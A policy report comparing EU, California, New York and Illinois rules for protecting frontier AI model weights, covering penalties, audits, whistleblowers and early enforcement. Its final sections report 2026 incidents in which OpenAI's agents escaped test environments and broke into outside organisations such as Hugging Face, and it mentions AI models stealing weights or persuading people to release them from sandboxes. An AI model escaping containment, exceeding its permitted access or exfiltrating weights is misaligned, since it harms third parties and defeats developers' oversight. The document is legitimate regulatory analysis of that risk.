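**Critical infrastructure.** The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 creates no duty to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Many companies had asked CISA to narrow the rule, so the final terms may differ from the proposal.

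AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but information technology is. The proposal would cover any company in one of these sectors if it is too large to count as a small business, along with smaller companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. A developer with $500 million in revenue would find it hard to argue that it belonged to neither group. Silent theft also fits the reporting trigger well, since an AI company that loses the confidentiality of its most valuable files has surely suffered a substantial loss. CISA could share the report with other federal agencies, but the public could not obtain it under freedom-of-information law.

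The NIS2 directive sets security and reporting duties for companies in listed sectors, which member states write into national law. AI development is not a listed sector. The directive covers Google, Microsoft and Amazon as cloud providers, and Meta as a social network. Whether it covers OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. It defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software as a service. A model that customers reach through an interface plausibly fits that definition.

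A 2024 implementing regulation largely clarifies which incidents count as significant for cloud providers and social networks. An incident counts if it has caused, or could cause, the theft of the company's trade secrets, even if no one is injured. Unpublished weights are valuable because they are secret, so they should qualify as trade secrets if the company has taken reasonable steps to protect them. The company must give a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, four days sooner than a report is due under the EU code.

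The regulation refers to the trade secrets of the "relevant entity", meaning the company that provides the listed service. If a separate company in the same group held the weights, the cloud business could argue that the stolen secrets were not its own.

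## Prescribed measures or disclosure

A law can tell developers how to protect model weights, or it can let them choose their own protections and require them to disclose what they do. California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure, while the EU went further towards prescribing measures. Studies of older laws suggest that publicity alone improves security only a little, and that reports to a regulator may do more. But New York's experience with banks shows that companies also fail to carry out controls that the law names. The evidence best supports requiring both a short list of basic controls that a regulator can update and a full account of each company's security that the regulator can read.

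### Four kinds of duty

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A rule can require specific measures, such as having two people approve every copy of the weights. It can require a result, such as security that would stop a criminal gang, and let the company decide how to achieve it. It can also require the company to plan, by working out how someone might steal its weights and writing procedures to prevent this.

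A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or an authority what it does. Coglianese and Lazer call disclosure an elementary form of the planning duty when lawmakers want it to change how managers behave, because a company has to gather information about a risk before publishing it. They do not treat disclosure as a separate type of rule.

A UK government review found that most laws mix these duties, often pairing goals with guidelines and safe harbours, and strict rules with exceptions. The rules on model weights also mix them.

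| Instrument | Named measures | Required result | Planning | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | "Adequate" protection | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| EU code | 25 defaults, with substitutes allowed | A Security Goal that the signatory sets, above a minimum | Framework and Model Report | Mostly to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | None | None | A framework that the developer must follow | To the public, with redactions |
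| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | None | A framework that the developer must follow | To the public "in detail", with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None | A framework that the developer must follow | To the public with redactions, and in full to a yearly auditor |

The three states require developers to disclose their commitments and keep them. A law can require planning without either requirement. The Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act, one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires companies that handle large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but they do not have to follow their plans and the public cannot read them. SB 53 is stricter on both points, but it does not require anyone to certify a developer's framework, whereas a state-authorized planner must certify each Massachusetts plan.

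The EU code combines a goal that the company sets for itself with a list of default measures.

Coglianese and Lazer also describe when each type of rule works best. Named measures suit companies that have similar operations and use technology that changes slowly, because one rule can then fit them all. Required results suit harms that a regulator can measure, such as a factory's emissions. A planning duty is most justified when the companies differ and the harm is hard to measure.

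Regulators can hardly measure how well developers protect model weights, because thefts are easy to hide. The leading developers are few and use similar chips and data centres, which favours prescribed measures, but their technology changes quickly, which favours requiring developers to plan their own security. On this analysis, a planning duty makes sense for the newest defences and prescribed measures for the controls that hardly change.

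Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator that imposes planning duties must get companies to take the public's interests into account in their plans and then carry the plans out. The state laws on frontier AI address only the second requirement.

### The argument for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue first that the technology changes quickly. When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Trusted hardware for AI chips, for example, became practical only after 2024, so a statute written that year would probably have left it out or required something companies could not yet use.

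The Carnegie Endowment's Singer and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may lock in useless rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to resolve it, because the law produces evidence that later laws can use.

This argument is weaker for weight security than for most other parts of AI safety. Researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but banks and governments have guarded secret files for decades. The argument also applies more to statutes than to rules that an agency can revise. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, published detailed answers about its login rule on 10 December 2025 and had amended two of them by late February (Mayer Brown, 2026). A legislature could state the aim in law and let an agency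 keep the list of controls current.

Developers also know their own systems better than any official does, including where copies of the weights sit during training and which controls would halt research. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find their own company's rules reasonable than rules from outside, which may lead to better compliance.

But a company that knows how to protect its weights may still have no reason to pay for the protection, and SB 53 allows a weak plan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that nothing in the law prevents a large company from declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. This slightly overstates the problem for weights, since a framework has to describe some security practices, however poor.

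Defenders of SB 53 can answer that weak plans embarrass companies and that companies can be sued for breaking their promises. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, the bill's author said that turning voluntary commitments into law would create a level playing field. SB 53 does this only in part, because a company that promises little still spends less on security than a careful rival.

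Disclosure also works only if readers can judge what they read. The more precisely a company describes its defences, the better its grounds for redacting the description, so readers mostly see general passages, which look much the same whether security is strong or weak. Even with a complete description, an outsider could not check whether, for example, two people approve each copy of the weights. Employees can check, and the law's whistleblower protections are a deterrent, although they depend on someone noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

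Customers have less reason to react to the theft of model weights than to an ordinary data breach. If a spy copies a chatbot's weights, the chatbot still works as well as before, and the customers' own data may be untouched. The people most at risk from the stolen copy may never have used the product.

### What data breach laws achieved

Laws on stolen personal data provide the best test of whether disclosing breaches improves security. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state required companies to notify people whose data had leaked. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) explains how these laws are meant to work. People who receive a notice can protect themselves or sue, and customers can move to companies that take better care of their data. The prospect of lawsuits and lost customers is supposed to make companies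 invest in security.

Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission and found a reduction of 6.1%. An earlier version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Romanosky and colleagues also cite an estimate that company breaches caused at most 35% of identity theft cases with a known source, so even a law that worked perfectly could not have eliminated identity theft.

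Vaaler and Greenwood used a nonprofit's database of breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found no decrease in either the number of breaches or the number of records lost. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, but not over the whole period.

Their result on breaches needs some caution, because a notification law also exposes breaches that companies would otherwise have hidden. If a law prevented 20 breaches and revealed another 20, the number of breaches in the database would not change. Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten write that these laws have made breaches more visible but that an unknown number remain hidden. This problem affects figures on identity theft less, because they come from the victims.

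*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) helps to explain why the results conflict. Earlier studies mostly treated the laws as alike, while Kesari estimated the effects of individual provisions. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path. Requiring companies to notify consumers reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%, as did giving victims a right to sue. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports by about 10%. Requiring notices even for low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports by about 5%.

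Two other studies examined whether the threat of publicity changes what companies do. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies. California's breach disclosure law led companies based there to run software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days at the lower end. Companies that used old server software were more likely to suffer a breach, but the law only modestly reduced the software's age.

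*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied Home Depot, a hardware chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Over 20 weeks, it compared 188 stores within three miles of a branch of the chain's main rival with 114 stores farther away. If customers wanted to punish the company, the stores near the rival should have lost more business. The study found no such difference and concludes that breach laws may be ineffective.

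That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The study's best estimate of the effect on sales is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study is therefore decent evidence against a mass boycott, but weak evidence against a smaller loss that might still worry managers.

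These studies suggest that publicity has a small effect, and there are reasons to expect an even smaller one for weights. Kesari found the largest effects where a notice helps people limit the damage, for example by cancelling a leaked card number. Nobody can disable a stolen model that way. Breach notices also follow a failure, whereas a framework describes defences that may never have faced a serious attack. Finally, the state laws lack the closest equivalent of a breach notice, because they do not require developers to report a theft that has injured nobody.

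The result on regulators is more encouraging for disclosure. Kesari argues that market mechanisms alone are unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role in investigating them. This favours the EU's approach, in which the AI Office receives an unredacted account of a company's security and learns of thefts within days. The comparison is imperfect because breach laws cover thousands of companies, while the rules on weights cover perhaps a dozen.

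### The argument for prescription

The main argument for prescribing specific controls is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 3%, and that a theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business and everyone else $5 billion. The control would save the company an expected 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year, so adopting it would lose the company $10 million a year. Everyone else would gain an expected $100 million a year. Publicity would change the company's decision only if it raised the cost of weak security by at least $10 million a year, and the evidence from breach laws gives little reason to expect that. A legal requirement with a large enough penalty would give the company a reason to adopt the control regardless of how customers react.

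The basic controls have also changed much less than the models. Encryption, strong login checks, access limited to a few people and approval by a second person all predate modern AI, and none seems likely to become useless soon. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* summarizes Coglianese's later view that prescriptive rules suit risks that are shared across companies and relatively stable. That description fits the risk that an employee copies a file much better than the risk that a model persuades someone to let it out of a sandbox, which is neither common to all companies nor stable.

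An auditor can also verify named controls. With access to a company's logs, the auditor can find out in an afternoon whether two people approved each copy of the weights last month. It is much harder to determine whether the company's security is "reasonable" or would stop a foreign intelligence service, and two competent experts might disagree.

Critics object that companies will comply only in form. A company could require a second person's approval and let that person click "yes" on every request, or encrypt the weights and leave the key on the same machine. Something similar may have happened under breach notification laws, many of which exempt encrypted data. Miller and Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, found that organizations in states with this exemption invested more in encryption. Yet Kesari found that identity theft reports were about 10% lower where notification rules also applied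 to encrypted data. Perhaps some companies had encrypted data mainly to avoid the duty to notify and had not protected the keys.

Requiring a result can limit box-ticking. Under the EU code, a signatory that adopts every listed measure but leaves its keys unsecured has not met its Security Goal. Requiring specific measures can also discourage companies from developing better ones, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, since a company gains little from inventing a cheaper control if the law still requires the old one. Allowing substitutes largely solves this problem but makes audits harder.

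Another objection is that a public list of required controls helps attackers by showing them what to expect. A list of basic controls reveals very little, because any serious thief already assumes that the weights are encrypted. The exact rate of outgoing data that triggers an alarm would be more useful to them, but a regulator can keep it confidential. Disclosure laws carry a greater risk of helping attackers, because the company has to describe its own defences and not just an industry minimum.

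Prescribed measures may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a security team over more revenue. The journalist Cassandre Coyer wrote that the latest and most technical of New York's financial rules may be hardest on smaller companies and on vendors that the rules do not formally cover (*New York's Latest Cyber Rules Pressure Small Companies, Vendors*, reposted by Dissent, 2025).

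New York's regulator partly addressed this by reserving some duties for the largest firms, which it calls "class A" companies, as Troutman Pepper's *New Amendments to NY DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) describes. The state AI laws could do something similar, since they already limit the framework duty to large developers. For weights, however, a lighter rule for small companies is risky because a thief will choose the developer with the weakest defences. Every frontier developer can afford a basic requirement such as approval by a second person, but not all can afford trusted hardware throughout training.

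### What happened when regulators named the controls

New York's financial regulation shows the benefits and limits of requiring specific security controls. It took effect in 2017 and set minimum security standards for banks and insurers (Fortune, *Here's When New York State's Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect*, 2017). The regulation allows some flexibility but explicitly requires multi-factor authentication, which means users must give a second proof of identity besides a password to log in.

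Four years later, many companies still had not implemented multi-factor authentication properly. The regulator called these weaknesses the most common gap that attackers exploited at financial companies, according to Faegre Drinker's *NYDFS Issues New Guidance on Multifactor Authentication and Cybersecurity Frameworks* (2021). Usually the control was missing, incomplete or badly configured. Between January 2020 and July 2021, incidents linked to these failures affected more than 18.3 million consumers.

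These figures show that requiring a specific control is not enough to make companies install it. They do not prove that prescription fails, because they do not show how many people would have been affected without the rule. The requirement also let the regulator identify the gap, count the victims and act. Orrick's *NYDFS addresses multi-factor authentication weaknesses* (2021) notes that the regulator had already taken two enforcement actions. If the rule had only required each bank to follow its own plan, a bank whose plan omitted the second login step would not have broken it.

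The regulator then tightened the rule. According to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026), covered companies have had to use multi-factor authentication for anyone who logs in to their systems since 1 November 2025, with limited exceptions, and they must certify their compliance with the regulation every year. The regulator also accepts reasonably equivalent or more secure controls, as Alston & Bird explain. The EU code similarly accepts substitutes.

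This experience carries over to AI quite well in some ways, since the controls are similar and New York's new AI office belongs to the same department. But the department regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*. A standard list saves a great deal of work with that many institutions, but officials need it less for a dozen AI developers, whose security they could examine individually. The attackers also differ. Most criminals who rob banks want money and will settle for an easier target, while an intelligence service that wants a particular model may keep trying until it succeeds.

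Only one study comes close to measuring whether prescriptive security rules prevent breaches. Dinerman's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, compared listed financial companies, which must follow federal security rules, with other listed companies between 2005 and 2020. The likelihood and severity of breaches differed significantly between the two groups, and Dinerman concludes, with some caveats, that the results support regulation. The rules may not be the cause, since financial companies differ from other companies in many ways, including how much money they lose when their security fails.

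The electric grid has had named controls for longer. Since the late 2000s, power companies in the United States have had to follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that federal regulators oversee. One standard requires operators of important systems to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and either install them or write a plan to reduce the risk. An auditor can verify compliance from dated records. The standards are less strict for facilities whose failure would do less damage.

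These standards show that strict, auditable rules can work in a complicated industry, but it is hard to tell how many attacks they have prevented. They applied across the country, so there are no similar American companies without them for comparison. Fixed numbers can also become outdated. Thirty-five days may have seemed prompt when people found most software flaws by hand, but it looks slow now that AI finds flaws in large numbers.

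The reason for protecting weights is closer to the reason for regulating the grid than to the reason for regulating banks. A failure at one power company can black out another's customers, just as a theft from one developer can harm people who never dealt with it. But grid standards mainly aim to keep equipment running, and a power company can restore service after an attack, while a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights.

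### Trust, verification and standards

Few of the people who shaped or studied SB 53 think that disclosure is enough. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after his veto, and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led it. The report proposed a policy of "trust but verify" and called for independent verification of companies' claims. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, as Swift (2025) reported in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. It also said that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that ARI quotes, and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding.

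California's law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed annual audits by outside auditors, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the business, but the enacted law does not require audits.

In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues defend the basic design of SB 53. They argue that companies should design their own practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. For weight security, the statute falls short of this intention because the Attorney General has no express right to read an unredacted framework. Singer and colleagues also call for stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and say that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". Cuéllar helped write the report before moving to Anthropic,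 and one of the report's advisers has since joined OpenAI. Both companies benefit from a law that lets them set their own standards, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

ARI supports SB 53 as a first step but considers it "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law. It wants outside verification, an agency that can update the rules, and powers to act in an emergency. It also wants the agency to set minimum standards, partly by identifying good practices in companies' existing commitments.

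Under that last proposal, published frameworks would show which controls companies find workable, and the agency could then require those controls of everyone. Approval by a second person would be an obvious candidate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law, so this gradual route may also be more politically realistic.

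Turning the promises in companies' frameworks into a legal minimum has one serious drawback, because companies that expect this have a reason to promise less. An agency could reduce this problem by also drawing on other sources, such as RAND's list, the EU code and auditors' confidential reports. A company could then not keep a control out of the rules by leaving it out of its framework.

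## Penalties, audits and enforcement so far

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for securing its weights inadequately. US state attorneys general can sue only if a large frontier developer breaks its own framework or a disclosure or reporting rule, and they can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined or sued a developer over weight security. But the EU's AI Office has formally asked leading developers how they stop people or AI models from stealing a model.

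### Who can act against a developer

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 of the AI Act. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. A fine can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that took adequate precautions and still lost its weights to an exceptionally skilled attacker should not be fined.

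The AI Office can also require a provider to correct a problem. In serious cases, WSGR notes, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to order a correction matters more for preventing theft than a recall does.

In California, New York and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 lists four grounds for them: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. The New York State Senate used the same list, and the Illinois General Assembly added failing to get the yearly audit.

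| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; financial regulator's new office for registration | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency for registration |
| Is weak security itself a breach? | Yes, if it is inadequate | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
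| Can smaller developers face it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Power to order a fix | Yes | Not in SB 53 | Not in the RAISE Act | Not in SB 315 |
| Penalties available from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

The AI statutes provide only for monetary penalties, not for orders to fix the problem. This matters when a company keeps breaking a promise about its weights. The Attorney General could sue again for each new violation, or perhaps ask for a court order under another law.

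New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers $1,000 for each day they have no current disclosure statement on file, or $365,000 a year in each state. The statement does not cover security, so this penalty does not help protect weights.

A New York developer may argue in court that someone else was responsible for any harm. After a theft, for example, it could blame the thief or its cloud provider. This defense would not help much if the state sued the developer for breaching its framework, since that claim does not depend on harm.

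### What the maximum penalties mean for a large company

For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum EU fine is $300 million. The maximum for one violation in California is $1 million, which is 0.01% of that turnover. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost $3 million, which is 0.03%. Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, so its maximum EU fine would be around $10.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

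The state totals depend on how a court counts violations, which none of the statutes explains. If a company promises in its framework to encrypt every copy of its weights and leaves 40 unencrypted, a court could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 40 violations. Penalties for 40 violations could reach $40 million in California, and $118 million in New York if the court treated all but the first as "subsequent". A court would probably be reluctant to multiply the penalty for a single mistake, and all three states tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

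These sums are small compared with the cost of security. The control discussed earlier costs $20 million a year and reduces the company's own expected loss from theft by $10 million, so dropping it saves a net $10 million a year. If the company had promised the control in its framework, one $1 million penalty would not make it worth keeping. Under EU law, a 1 in 30 chance each year of paying the full $300 million would be enough to cancel the saving.

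The comparison leaves out the embarrassment of a lawsuit, which could cost a company more than the penalty, especially one that sells to governments or banks. But in all three states, a company that never promised the control would face neither the lawsuit nor the penalty.

New York's legislature first chose maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final figures, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Even $30 million would have been 0.3% of the example company's turnover.

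### Smaller developers

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must report critical safety incidents in all three states, but the AI statutes do not penalize it for failing to do so, because their main penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but these sections do not penalize them for doing so. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could hide a theft that had led to a death without owing a penalty under these sections.

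A developer might still face consequences under other laws. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices, but a court would have to decide whether that law can fill a gap the legislature left in SB 53.

The EU rules have the opposite effect, because smaller providers face a higher maximum fine relative to their turnover. The EUR 15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than EUR 500 million in turnover, and it equals 15% for a provider with EUR 100 million. The Commission would still have to keep the fine proportionate.

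### Information requests and model access in the EU

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. A company with weak security may therefore get a chance to fix the problem before the AI Office takes any formal step, and the public may never hear about it.

The first formal power is to request documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can be fined for failing to respond or for giving incomplete or misleading information. If a company claimed that two people approved every copy of its weights, but one engineer could copy them alone, it would risk a fine for the misleading answer as well as for the weak control.

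A request for information is the best official route for finding weaknesses in how a company secures its model weights, because the AI Office can choose what to ask. It could request the list of people who can copy the weights, the logs of recent copies, and the results of the last staged attack. If the company has signed the EU code, the AI Office could check the answers against the company's Model Report. Non-signatories have sent no such report, so the request may give the AI Office its first detailed look at their defences.

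The AI Office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. These tests could show whether a model is good at cyberattacks, and therefore how strong its protection needs to be, but not who can copy its weights. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which set out the AI Office's investigative and corrective powers, do not mention data centre inspections, so the AI Office mostly depends on what companies and their employees tell it.

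The AI Office also has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and probably only some of them know how to secure a data centre. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its lead scientific adviser, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

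### New York's new office

New York has separated the body that receives information from the one that can sue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version moved oversight from the Attorney General to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can charge developers for its costs, which should make it less dependent on the state budget. But only the Attorney General can seek penalties, apart from the daily charge for missing or false registration.

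The office will receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Neither is likely to reveal weak weight security. Developers do not have to report a theft until someone is hurt, and a summary of how a model might misbehave inside the company need not describe who can copy the model. The RAISE Act also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer.

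The office could partly solve this problem by using its rulemaking power to require developers to send it their complete frameworks. It could then read the redacted passages on security and refer contradictions to the Attorney General, but it would still need someone to tell it whether a company followed its framework.

### The Illinois audit

The yearly audit in Illinois comes closest to a direct check on whether companies keep their promises to secure model weights. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

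The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework. The company may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, because notes on its defences would be valuable to a thief. These precautions are sensible, but a company could also use them to slow and hinder the audit.

Suppose a company's framework promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights. An auditor who compared the access logs with the approvals would quickly find an engineer who had made copies without them. But the audit covers only compliance with the section on frameworks, so the auditor would find no fault with a company that openly let 900 engineers make copies.

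The auditor must also provide a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, which might include an opinion on the quality of its security. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act does not define "detailed assessment" and reads the passage as concerning implementation of the framework. An auditor who wants to be hired again has little reason to volunteer broader criticism. The act also requires access to experts in the safety of frontier models, which is a different field from cybersecurity.

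*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering compliance with the act's obligations generally. The act's text is narrower, because incident reporting is in another section. An auditor could therefore examine how the framework handles incidents without having to check whether the company reported every incident to the state.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The report must describe any material deviation from the rules, so it could give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. However, the company may redact what is necessary to protect its cybersecurity. A finding that one person acting alone could copy the weights would be useful to a spy, so the company could justify redacting it, at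 least until it had fixed the problem.

DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report. However, the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the legislature expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could presumably demand a report during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate. Giving officials automatic access, under the same security rules as the auditor, would make the audit much more useful for securing weights.

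### What whistleblowers can report

An employee is often the only person outside management who knows that a company's security is weak. California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They define such incidents more broadly than the state's reporting rule does, and include unauthorized access to model weights that results in property damage or loss. A security engineer who guards the weights should therefore qualify, but a product engineer who notices an unencrypted copy probably would not.

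The product engineer's protection depends largely on what the company has promised. If its framework requires encryption, the unencrypted copy violates SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations. If the framework does not require it, there may be no violation to report. A covered employee could still report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the weak security could contribute to a catastrophe. This is easier to show if the model can help build a biological weapon.

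Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems too strong for the employees who qualify. Once they show that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court may also make the company pay their legal fees. These rules also cover smaller frontier developers, so a start-up can lose a retaliation lawsuit over an incident even if it faces no penalty for hiding that incident.

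Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This may be the most useful way to report weak weight security, because the company can fix the problem without disclosing it to outsiders.

Illinois will protect a similar group from January 2027 and will also let them contact its Emergency Management Agency. But its act omits California's rules on proof and legal fees, and its main penalty section does not cover retaliation, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

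The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a tool for public complaints and another tool for companies that build on someone else's model. An engineer in San Francisco could use the confidential channel, but SB 53 would not protect them for doing so, because it covers only reports to California's Attorney General, US federal authorities and certain people inside the company. This gap matters because the AI Office is the regulator with the clearest power to act on inadequate security.

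### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the EU, so it saw the process from their side.

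At least some of these questions concern the theft of weights. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know about cybersecurity and physical protection to prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. Other questions covered access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies and said some providers had not received the request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

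According to Euractiv, the EU sent security questions to developers of the most advanced models and a separate set of requests, on copyright, to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the EU had questioned dozens of companies, but this does not mean that dozens had to describe how they guard their weights.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September. After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He was describing its powers, and no recall appears to have followed.

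On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also named the two companies and described an investigation into the agents that had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, but Constantin's outlet had not verified this.

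A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. Insufficient documents may mean that a company's security was weak, or only that its answers were brief. The reported cases also involve models getting out of their test environments, which is related to weight security but is a different failure. A model that can get out might be able to take its weights with it, but neither company has reported this.

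The reporting duty seems to have worked in at least one case. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notice is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much it disclosed about the agents' access to OpenAI's own cluster.

### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If the exemption also covers the security of models under development, the Commission could not fine a company for failing to protect the weights of its best unreleased model, even though a thief might want those most.

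The lawyers' argument is weaker for a model already on sale in the EU, because Article 55 plainly covers its weights and a company could not avoid the duty by also using the model in experiments. The argument is stronger for a model that the company never intends to sell. Signatories to the EU code commit to protecting weights throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the AI Act. The Commission could still cite Recital 115 and the code, which are both written on the assumption that risks can arise before launch.

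The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching it. OpenAI could therefore contest a fine over the break-in, although the Commission could still act on weak security that continued after 2 August.

### The record in California and New York

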